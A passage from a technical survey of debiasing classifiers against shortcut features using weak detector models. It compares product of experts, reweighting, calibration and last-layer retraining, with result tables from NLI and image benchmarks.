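| 10% with the lowest EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% by separate scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Choosing the images with the highest EL2N scores worked well on Waterbirds, where they are probably a good mix of bias-conflicting and other images. On MetaShift and UrbanCars, it did much worse than choosing at random. Many of the high-scoring images there may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, or so many may conflict with the shortcut that the correlation reverses in the subset. Either way, an example's overall difficulty is a poor guide to whether a shortcut is involved.

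Separate scores did better on all four datasets, but they depend on the first network learning the shortcut and little else. On data like the two staircases, where a network learns parts of both features at once, the shortcut score would also reflect some of the task.

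## How weak should the weak model be?

A detector that is too weak misses shortcuts that the strong model will learn. If the detector is too strong, it learns much of the task itself, and the strong model then learns not to rely on what the detector learned, including the parts that are useful for the task. Researchers have looked for a usable range by varying the detector's size, training time and confidence.

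### Larger detectors and collapse

Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned weak BERT models with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters on MNLI, froze each one, and used it to train BERT-base in a product of experts. As the weak model grew, BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs rose up to a point, while its MNLI accuracy fell, slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest weak model, BERT-base got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI.

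The 97% is a sign of collapse. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so the model averages 50% on HANS, the same as a model that never predicts entailment. Its MNLI score is below the 33% expected from guessing. Sanh and colleagues describe the result as trading in-distribution performance for better out-of-distribution performance.

To do worse than guessing, a model must have information about the right answer and use it backwards. The product of experts can cause this if the detector is good but overconfident. Suppose the detector gives its preferred label a probability of 0.95 and the other two 0.025 each, but is right only 85% of the time, with its errors split evenly. If the strong model has no further information, its best output is proportional to the true probabilities divided by the detector's:

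preferred label: 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89

each other label: 0.075 / 0.025 = 3

After normalisation, the detector's preferred label gets 13% and the others get 44% each, so the strong model avoids the label that is usually correct. On HANS, both TinyBERT and BERT-base mostly answer "entailment", and the detectors between them in size probably do too. A strong model that has learned to avoid the detector's answer would reject almost every entailment, as this one did.

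Sanh and colleagues explain the decline by how many examples the detector gets confidently right and confidently wrong. A larger detector gets more examples confidently right, and these have almost no effect on the strong model. It also makes fewer confident errors, so the strong model has to learn mainly from a small, unusual set of remaining examples. Some of these are probably mislabelled. Even TinyBERT's confident errors were among the examples that are hardest to learn during training, where earlier work had found many wrong labels.

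Memorisation may also have contributed, because each detector scored the same examples it had trained on, and a larger network can memorise more of them. Its confidence on those examples then exaggerates how well it has learned the task. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of memorisation from that of size, so a large detector that scored only unseen examples might do less damage.

### Easy tasks need weaker detectors

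Dagaev and colleagues compared only two detector sizes, but they tested both on 45 pairs of image classes. Weights from the small linear network revealed which images had a planted shortcut, while weights from a copy of the strong network did not.

To measure the effect on the strong model, they added its improvement on images with a misleading shortcut to its change, usually a loss, on images without one:

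benefit = [logit(m₁) − logit(m₀)] + [logit(c₁) − logit(c₀)]

Here m is accuracy on the misleading images, c is accuracy on the clean ones, the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for reweighted and ordinary training, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). If reweighting raised m from 30% to 80% and lowered c from 95% to 93%, the benefit would be 2.23 − 0.36 = 1.88.

The benefit was positive for almost every pair of classes with the small detector, but often negative with the large one. In both cases it shrank as the pair became easier to tell apart. Dagaev and colleagues think the detector learns part of the task when the task is easy. Another possible reason is that a strong network relies less on the shortcut when the task is easy, so there is less bias to correct. The results fit both explanations because Dagaev and colleagues measured how easy a pair was by the strong network's accuracy, not the detector's.

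If their explanation is right, no detector is weak enough for every task. Dagaev and colleagues say that no simple procedure guarantees a good choice, and suggest relying on judgement about the problem. For example, a one-layer network's success at classifying medical images would be suspicious, so such a network could serve as a detector for that task.

### Why freezing worked for one group and failed for another

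Clark and colleagues reported in 2020 that freezing a smaller network and training the strong model against it always gave poor results. That year, the same approach worked for Sanh and colleagues, who used TinyBERT. The main difference seems to be how well the weak models could do the task.

A useful measure is the detector's own advantage over guessing as a share of the strong model's, (detector − guessing) / (strong − guessing). The table includes the undertrained BERT from Utama and colleagues and the bag-of-words detector from earlier experiments by He and colleagues. All the detectors were frozen.

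| Detector | Task | Detector alone | Strong model, ordinary training | Share of advantage | Effect on the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT after 2,000 examples | MNLI | 61–65% | 84.5% | 54–62% | HANS improved, MNLI fell about 4 points |
| TinyBERT | MNLI | 66.9% | 84.5% | 66% | HANS improved, MNLI fell about 3 points |
| Bag of words | SNLI | 81.2% | 90.8% | 83% | SNLI fell about 6 points |
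| Branch from an early image layer | ImageNet animals | about 81% | 90.7% | 87% | Poor performance |
| Network on intermediate LXMERT features | Questions about images | 67% | 73.4% | not comparable | Poor performance |

The detectors that worked reached about two thirds of the strong model's advantage or less, and those that failed reached well over four fifths. Five cases are too few to establish a threshold, and this measure doesn't capture what a detector has learned. On SQuAD, TinyBERT's F1 was less than half of BERT-base's, yet the product of experts did more harm than good.

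Clark and colleagues deliberately chose detectors that were smaller networks but still did well alone, so that they could capture a wide range of biases. This choice suits joint training, where the strong model can take over part of the task, but it does not suit freezing the detector.

Joint training also limits how strong the weak model can be. On the animal photographs, Clark and colleagues built detectors on features from successive blocks of the strong network. The first block gave positive results and the second slightly weaker ones, but the third gave negative results. On MNLI, detectors built on layer 3 or layer 6 of BERT did not work at all, possibly because even BERT's lower layers can represent a lot. Using features from an early layer of a pretrained network therefore doesn't guarantee a weak detector.

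### Different shortcuts need different detectors

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, varied the detector separately for five known shortcuts. For each shortcut, they trained detectors only on examples with that feature, used them in a product of experts with BERT-base, and tested the strong model on examples that have the feature but break the pattern. The table gives percent accuracy on those test examples. The simple detector is a multilayer perceptron for the first two shortcuts and logistic regression for the others.

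| Shortcut | No detector | Simple | BERT-tiny | BERT-mini | BERT-small | BERT-medium | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (FEVER) | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| Evidence alone (FEVER) | 88.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| All hypothesis words in the premise (MNLI) | 28.6 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 40.7 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise (MNLI) | 14.4 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 33.8 | 30.7 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
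| Negation in the hypothesis (MNLI) | 77.2 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 60.8 |

No size was best in every case, but many of the differences between sizes are small compared with the variation between the three runs, which reached several points for the two overlap shortcuts. The result for BERT-base on claims may also be partly due to the set-up, because Zhao and colleagues used a BERT-base model to decide which claims were predictable.

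The pattern is clearest for negation, where accuracy fell steadily as the detector grew and, with BERT-base, was 16 points below ordinary training. A large detector trained on negated sentences presumably learns to do inference on them, rather than just learning that negation favours contradiction. For word overlap, BERT-tiny did better than logistic regression on hand-built features, so a detector can also be too weak.

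Combining the best detector for each shortcut raised accuracy on HANS to 70.6%, compared with 67.1% for logistic regression alone, but lowered accuracy on MNLI by about two points. On FEVER's symmetric test, the combination scored 69.1% and the perceptron 59.9%. Accuracy on FEVER's ordinary development set also rose, from 86.1% to 93.3%, which is odd for a method that removes a useful shortcut. Label frequencies differ between FEVER's training and development sets, so part of both FEVER gains may come from removing a preference for the common labels.

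This procedure requires a list of shortcuts and a test for each, so it cannot be used for unknown biases. It suggests a problem with general-purpose detectors, which have one fixed strength for all shortcuts. Removing a shortcut that is irrelevant to the test set can also lower accuracy. HANS contains no negation, yet using a BERT-tiny detector for negation lowered the strong model's accuracy on it from 63.1% to 59.9%.

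A detector built for a particular test is not always the best one for that test. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues gave BERT extra training on examples that a model designed for HANS had forgotten. This raised HANS accuracy less than training on examples from their general-purpose small models did, but it also lowered MNLI accuracy less.

### Two theorems about confidence

Two detectors with the same accuracy can have very different effects, because the product of experts divides by the detector's probabilities. Xiong and colleagues prove two results about detectors whose probabilities are wrong. Both results assume that the task has two equally common classes, that the strong model fits its training target perfectly, and that shortcut features S and task features T are independent given the label.

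Let G(l) be the set of examples to which the detector gives probability l for class 0. The calibration error on this set is

|l − P(Y = 0 | G(l))|

Debiasing performance is the share of G(l) on which the strong model predicts the most probable label given the task features. The constant α is the lowest probability that this label ever has given those features, so it measures how decisive they are.

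Theorem 1 assumes that the shortcut's true probability, P(Y = 0 | S), stays within ε of some value l₀ on G(l). There is then a threshold δ such that, once the calibration error exceeds δ, debiasing performance declines as the error grows. If α is below 1/2 + ε / (2l₀(1 − l₀) + 2ε²), the threshold is less than 2ε. Otherwise it lies between C and C + 2ε, where

C = l₀ − ε − (l₀ + ε) / [(l₀ + ε) + (1 − l₀ − ε) · α / (1 − α)]

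C grows with α, so decisive task features tolerate more miscalibration.

The idea is easier to follow in odds. After the division, the strong model's odds are

task odds × (true shortcut odds / detector's shortcut odds)

With perfect calibration, the fraction is 1 and only the task odds remain. A miscalibrated detector changes the answer only if its error outweighs the task evidence. Suppose the shortcut truly gives class 0 a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and the task features always favour one label by at least 4 to 1. The detector's odds can then be wrong by a factor of up to four without changing any answers, so its probability for class 0 can be anywhere between about 0.69 and 0.97. There is less room for overconfidence than for underconfidence because a small change in probability near 1 is a large change in odds.

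Theorem 2 is about in-distribution accuracy. Let Ŷ be the label that all the evidence in the training distribution favours. The strong model gives a different label if and only if

b(Ŷ) > P(Y = Ŷ | X)

The strong model goes wrong exactly where the detector is more confident in the best answer, Ŷ, than the full evidence warrants. With two classes, this follows because the strong model chooses Ŷ when P(Ŷ | X) / b(Ŷ) is larger than (1 − P(Ŷ | X)) / (1 − b(Ŷ)), which simplifies to P(Ŷ | X) > b(Ŷ). For example, if the full evidence gives entailment a probability of 0.95 and the detector gives it 0.99, the strong model gives it only 0.16.

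The mechanism is the same as in the three-class calculation for the collapsed model. A large detector has already used most of the evidence, so even slight overconfidence puts it above the limit on many examples.

### What recalibration achieved

Recalibrating a detector requires no knowledge of the bias, only labelled data from the training distribution. Xiong and colleagues tried two methods. Temperature scaling divides the detector's logits by a single number τ, chosen to minimise the ordinary loss. A τ above 1 makes the detector less confident but never changes its predicted label. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear function to the log probabilities, then a softmax, and can change the predicted label.

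They applied both methods to detectors for known shortcuts and to a BERT trained on 2,000 examples for three epochs, following Utama and colleagues. The table gives the strong model's accuracy when trained with the product of experts.

| Detector | Test | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI | 82.8% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Word overlap | HANS | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
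| Hypothesis only | MNLI | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI, hard part | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Claim only | FEVER | 84.0% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Claim only | FEVER, symmetric | 62.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Undertrained BERT | MNLI | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| Undertrained BERT | HANS | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |

The undertrained BERT is the most relevant case for unknown biases. Dirichlet calibration cut its calibration error from 7.4 to 1.5 percentage points but hardly changed its accuracy (63.2% before, 63.4% after), so the strong model's improvement must come from better probabilities. The strong model regained 1.6 points on MNLI, much more than the variation between runs. Its 1.7-point gain on HANS is less certain because scores there varied by up to 2.4 points, and Xiong and colleagues used HANS to choose which epoch's model to report.

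The results also support the second theorem's prediction about whether recalibration raises or lowers accuracy. The overlap detector and the undertrained BERT were overconfident, and recalibrating them raised MNLI accuracy. Recalibration made the underconfident hypothesis-only detector more confident, and MNLI accuracy fell slightly.

Recalibrating the detector did not help Learned-Mixin on HANS. With the overlap detector, its score fell from 65.5% to 62.7% after Dirichlet calibration. The theorems don't cover Learned-Mixin because it adjusts the detector's influence for each example. On photographs, where the detector was a network limited to small image patches, recalibration made no consistent difference. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image labels are less disputed than NLI labels, which would mean a higher α and more tolerance for a badly calibrated detector.

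### Overconfidence on purpose

Utama and colleagues chose their detector by a rule that seems to contradict this. They tried every combination of 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples with one to five epochs, and looked for a model that met two conditions on training examples it had not seen:

- Its accuracy is about 60% to 70%.
- It gives its chosen label a probability above 0.9 on more than 90% of the examples.

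A weak model of this kind usually gives its predictions a probability of at least 90% but is right about two thirds of the time, so it is overconfident by design.

Different comparisons explain part of the conflict. Utama and colleagues found that an overconfident detector worked better than an early checkpoint that was too unsure to affect the strong model much, but they did not test a well-calibrated detector. Xiong and colleagues started from the same recipe, calibrated the detector, and got better results on MNLI without losing the gain on HANS. Training on a few examples for several epochs produces a detector that distinguishes between examples, and recalibration can then correct the scale of its probabilities.

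Utama and colleagues' annealing schedule already partly recalibrates the detector. Raising the detector's probabilities to a power and normalising them is equivalent to temperature scaling, with τ equal to one divided by the power. Their schedule ends at a power of 0.8, or τ = 1.25. This reduces overconfidence, and on MNLI it raised product-of-experts accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9%. Recalibration did only slightly better, at 82.3%.

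How confident the detector should be also depends on the loss. Of the same 100 examples that share only a shortcut feature, 90 are in class 1 and five are in each of two other classes. Ideally, the strong model would output 0.33 for class 1. The table shows what it outputs at different levels of detector confidence in class 1, with the rest of the detector's probability split evenly between the other two classes.

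| Detector's probability for class 1 | Strong model with example reweighting | Strong model with product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 (calibrated) | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The product of experts needs a calibrated detector. Example reweighting with the weight 1 − b(y) removes too little of the shortcut when the detector is calibrated, and a little overconfidence happens to correct this. With much more overconfidence, both methods teach the strong model to avoid class 1. Overconfidence is therefore easier to justify for reweighting than for the product of experts, although the two methods did equally well on HANS in Utama and colleagues' experiments.

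The accuracy target of 60% to 70% may not carry over to other tasks. Random guessing gets a third of the examples right on MNLI but half on a task with two classes, so a detector with 65% accuracy has learned much less on the two-class task.

### Choosing settings without knowing the bias

A method for unknown biases should not need examples of the bias to choose its settings. Most published results do not meet this standard:

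| Method | Information used to choose settings |
|---|---|
| Undertrained BERT (Utama and colleagues) | Training data only |
| Mixed capacity ensembles (Clark and colleagues) | Development data from the same distribution as the out-of-distribution tests, except for HANS |
| TinyBERT, when testing on other NLI datasets (Sanh and colleagues) | Development data from each target dataset |
| Recalibrated detectors (Xiong and colleagues) | HANS test results, for the choice of epoch |
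| Detectors matched to shortcuts (Zhao and colleagues) | A test set for each known shortcut |
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | Validation data with group labels |

Methods vary in how much they depend on dataset-specific information for tuning. Tuning the loss weight w in Clark and colleagues' method separately for each dataset would have raised accuracy by less than a point, so that method depends little on such information once someone has found a reasonable value for w.

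Just Train Twice depends heavily on tuning with group labels. Liu and colleagues tuned each of three methods once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels, and once for average accuracy, which does not. One of them, CVaR DRO, minimises the loss on the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data.

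| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. All three methods then do worse than ordinary training, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, although Liu and colleagues had also used group labels to tune that baseline.

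Relying less on a shortcut usually lowers average accuracy on data that contains it, so tuning for average accuracy favours settings that leave the shortcut in place. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically led to longer training and weaker regularisation. One of the settings is how long to train the first network, which affects its strength as a detector. Training it for too short or too long a time also lowers worst-group accuracy.

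Few labels are needed, however. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 images, a tenth of the usual validation set, but only 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough for 82.2%. The harder requirement is that someone must already know which shortcut to label, which means the bias is no longer unknown.

Kumar's blurring test doesn't need a stopping point or group labels, but it does require choosing a blur strength. Kumar set it to about a tenth of the image width and didn't test other values.

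### Practical checks

Several checks need only ordinary labelled data:

1. Compare the detector's accuracy with the strong model's, relative to guessing. Frozen detectors have worked at up to about two thirds of the strong model's advantage and have done serious damage above four fifths.
2. Let the detector score only examples it has not trained on. Someone who wants to use the whole dataset can split it into parts and train a separate detector for each part on the others.
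3. Compare the detector's probabilities with how often it is right on held-out data. Before using a product of experts, rescale them with a temperature.
4. Read a sample of the detector's confident errors. If there are hardly any, or most are mislabelled, the strong model has little to learn from them.
5. Train strong models with detectors of several strengths. A sudden fall in in-distribution accuracy, or a label that the strong model almost never predicts, means the detector is too strong.
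6. On a test such as HANS, report accuracy separately for examples that follow the shortcut and examples that break it. A model that simply reverses the shortcut will do well on only one of them.

These checks are much better at finding a detector that is too strong than one that is too weak. If a detector misses the shortcut, the strong model trains almost as usual and keeps its in-distribution accuracy, so the result looks the same as debiasing that succeeded without lowering accuracy. Distinguishing the two requires some data on which the shortcut fails.

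## Does the strong model stop relying on the shortcut?

A higher score on a challenge set such as HANS means the strong model's predictions follow one known shortcut less often. The model may still do no better on other data, because it may have replaced one shortcut with another. It may also still represent the shortcut internally. Only the improvement on challenge sets has consistent support.

### Transfer to other datasets

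Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested it, without further tuning, on four other NLI datasets. The table shows BERT's accuracy after ordinary training and the change, in percentage points, with each detector.

| Detector | SICK | RTE | GLUE diagnostic set | SciTail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 55.2% | 63.6% | 58.6% | 65.4% | 60.7% |
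| Word overlap | +1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Undertrained BERT | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Undertrained BERT, annealed | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.1 |

The undertrained detector improved accuracy on all four datasets, but only by about one point on average, compared with about six on HANS. Without annealing, most of the total gain came from SICK. The overlap detector slightly lowered accuracy on RTE and the diagnostic set. Utama and colleagues conclude that addressing several biases at once generalises better than addressing one, but differences of half a point are weak evidence for this.

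These tests covered only confidence regularisation, the gentlest of the three losses. When Sanh and colleagues used the product of experts with TinyBERT, transfer results ranged from a gain of more than four points to a drop of six. So a model that does better on HANS doesn't reliably do better on other datasets.

### What a probe can extract

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal representation, while the model stays frozen. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, applied linear probes to the vector that BERT's final layer uses to classify a sentence pair. Separate probes predicted whether the hypothesis contained a negative word such as "not" or "nobody", whether all its words occurred in the premise, and whether it was an unbroken part of the premise. Half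 of the examples had the property being predicted, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A probe's accuracy does not show how much data it needed to get there, so they also measured description length. Imagine sending the probe's yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the vectors. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, the sender transmits a small first block at that price, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use its predictions to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The score is the compression

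C = (bits without a probe) / (bits with the probe)

A compression of 1 means the probe extracted nothing, and a compression of 4 means encoding a label takes a quarter of a bit on average. For models trained on MNLI, the table compares compression with accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs that use the same shortcut.

| Strong model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Unbroken part: compression | Unbroken part: HANS |
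|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Confidence regularisation, undertrained BERT | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, undertrained BERT | 4.1 | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
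| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

Every debiased model made better predictions on HANS than the ordinary model, but the shortcut was also easier to extract from all of these models. Stronger debiasing made extraction even easier. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised the exponent γ of the focal loss from 1 to 4, compression, their measure of how easily the shortcut can be extracted, also rose.

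The correlation between compression and improvement on the challenge set was positive for six of the seven combinations of dataset and shortcut (0.29 to 0.76) but negative for one, negation in MNLI (−0.26). Each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models. On SNLI, two of the debiased models had lower overlap compression than the ordinary model (4.2 and 4.1, compared with 4.6) but still did better on HANS. On FEVER, compression increased only slightly, from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31.

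*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on MNLI and got the same result. Overlap compression rose from 3.29 after ordinary training to 3.68 with either reweighting or the product of experts, and to 4.34 with confidence regularisation.

### Why debiasing can strengthen the trace of a shortcut

The debiasing losses depend on the strong model only through its output, so they don't reward it for removing the shortcut from its representation. Some of them reward it for recognising the shortcut. Confidence regularisation trains the model to be unsure on examples that the weak model solves, so the model has to tell those examples apart from the rest. Focal loss with γ = 2 can train the model to avoid the label that the shortcut suggests, which requires detecting the shortcut.

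The product of experts, by contrast, ideally trains the strong model to ignore the shortcut. This may be why the product of experts with a frozen TinyBERT had the lowest compression of the debiased models, although Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation.

They point out that a more extractable shortcut is not necessarily bad, because a model may need to represent negation in more detail to generalise. A general improvement in the representation could also make the shortcut more extractable, but they found little sign of one. On nine tests of linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, the debiased models scored about the same as the ordinary one.

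A probe can also extract information that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Suppose the representation is two numbers, t for the task evidence and s for the shortcut, and the final layer computes 1·t + 0·s. A probe can recover s perfectly, but changing s never changes the model's answer. So the probing results are good evidence against the claim that debiasing removes the shortcut from the representation, but they don't contradict the improvement on HANS.

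Removing the shortcut takes a loss that acts on the representation itself. Lyu and colleagues build one using a small weak model, following Sanh and colleagues. For each example, the loss pulls its representation towards dissimilar examples of the same class on which the weak model was confidently wrong. It pushes the representation away from the examples of other classes that the weak model treats as most similar. They report better out-of-distribution accuracy with no drop in in-distribution accuracy. Overlap compression fell to 2.79, below that of ordinary training, which means the shortcut was harder to extract, but the probe was still right 85% of the time.

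### Switching to another shortcut

Researchers can find out what a debiased model uses only by changing the input and watching the predictions. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) does this with six artificial tasks. Three use pairs of number sequences and require comparing their first numbers, comparing the sums of their first five numbers, or checking whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentence pairs and require recognising synonyms, evaluating "and" and "or", or working out what a pronoun refers to.

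Each training set contained two shortcuts. The targeted shortcut was a single word or number that correlated with the label. The hidden shortcut was a match between the two inputs, such as the same added phrase in both sentences. The researchers debiased BERT only against the targeted shortcut, using probabilities from a hand-specified detector. They measured how often BERT's predictions agreed with each shortcut on test data where neither shortcut was related to the correct answer. A model that ignored a shortcut would agree with it 50% of the time.

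Reweighting and the product of experts reduced agreement with the targeted shortcut from 85–99% to 47–50%, a perfect result by the usual standard. The table shows how they affected reliance on the hidden shortcut and accuracy on test data with neither shortcut.

| Task | Hidden shortcut: ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy: ordinary | Product of experts |
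|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Sums | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Divisibility | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| "And" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Pronouns | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

Reweighting and the product of experts made the models rely more on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. On divisibility and pronouns, the two tasks BERT could not learn at all, the models followed it almost every time. Confidence regularisation increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. It was also less effective against the targeted shortcut, which still determined the direction of 68% of predictions on the pronoun task. DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model, behaved much like BERT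 on the three language tasks.

In a second experiment, the targeted shortcut was the only one in the data. Debiasing with reweighting or the product of experts raised accuracy on the first-number task from 86.7% to about 95%. It brought no clear gain on the other five tasks, and accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed at chance. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can help when a model is able to learn the task but relies on a shortcut instead, and that it can't help when the model is unable to learn the task. The pronoun task had only 2,080 training examples, so a lack of data may partly explain the result there.

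A general-purpose weak model might have learned both shortcuts, leaving the strong model no easy replacement. Ravichander and colleagues' design still applies to such a model if the targeted shortcut represents everything the weak model detects and the hidden one represents everything it misses. On a test set built for the targeted shortcut, debiasing would look completely successful whether or not the weak model had also learned the hidden one.

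### Comparing what the two models rely on

Amirkhani and Pilehvar found that the weak and strong models often rely on different parts of the input, so the product of experts may down-weight examples that the strong model would have solved without the shortcut. In *Guide the Learner* (2023), Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar try to avoid this by comparing which words the two models rely on.

For each word, they multiply its embedding by the gradient of the predicted class's logit and take the length of the result as the word's importance. The cosine similarity ρ between the two models' lists of importances runs from 0 to 1. If q(y) is the combined probability of the correct label in the product of experts, the loss is

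ρ* · L_product + α(1 − ρ*) · L_ordinary, with ρ* = ρ^(q(y)^β)

Suppose the models rely on different words (ρ = 0.3) and β = 1. If the weak model is right and q(y) is 0.95, ρ* is 0.32, so the ordinary loss has most of the weight and the strong model can learn from the example. If the weak model is wrong and q(y) is 0.05, ρ* is 0.94, so the product of experts has almost all of the weight.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric |
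|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| Product of experts | 81.1% | 68.0% | 80.1% | 62.7% |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 66.6% | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| With word importances | 82.8% | 68.1% | 85.5% | 67.0% |

On MNLI, the method kept all of the product of experts' gain on HANS and recovered 1.7 points of in-distribution accuracy. Much of the gain on FEVER comes from using a different weak model. The method used a BERT that read only the claim, while the two comparison methods used TinyBERT. With the claim-only model and no word importances, the method already scored 65.2% on the symmetric test. Word importances added 1.8 points, but scores varied by about two points between runs.

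### Retraining only the last layer

All of these methods assume that the strong model has to learn different features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that ordinary training usually already produces features for both the task and the shortcut, but that the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

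The paper's main evidence comes from versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. The researchers trained a network on each version and tested it on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
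| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background did badly on such images, but it recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights. They used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could recover the harder feature from the network's representation almost as well as if the digit had never been there. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the harder pictures were of handwritten digits or clothes, but not if they were of cars and trucks.

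The remedy follows directly:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of data in which all groups are equally common.

With balanced validation data, worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. These results are better than Just Train Twice's on all four datasets and close to group DRO's on all but MNLI, where accuracy was three points lower. The comparison with Just Train Twice is uneven because that method used the group labels only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues answer that anyone who has such labels should train on them.

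Later work supports the claim about features, with some limits. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from methods designed for robustness, and that architecture and pretraining strongly affect feature quality. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that a classifier using features from all layers does better. Retraining only the last layer was also not enough in one of the original experiments, where an ImageNet network based 21% of its decisions on shape. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal textures raised that share to 34%, while training the whole network on those images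 raised it to 81%.

This account makes the probing results less surprising. If reliance on a shortcut depends mostly on how the last layer weights the features, a model can stop using the shortcut while still representing it.

### Weak models as a source of balanced data

If Kirichenko and colleagues are right, a weak model is not needed to make the strong model learn new features. But retraining the last layer still requires balanced data, and nobody can balance the groups by hand when the bias is unknown. Detectors can help balance them.

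In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) collect held-out examples on which an early checkpoint of the strong model disagrees with the finished model. They then adjust only the finished model's last layer on those examples. This needed as few as 20 labels from the held-out data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
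|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer adjusted on disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer retrained, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

(CivilComments scores are higher here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' results because LaBonte and colleagues merged all demographic groups into one category.)

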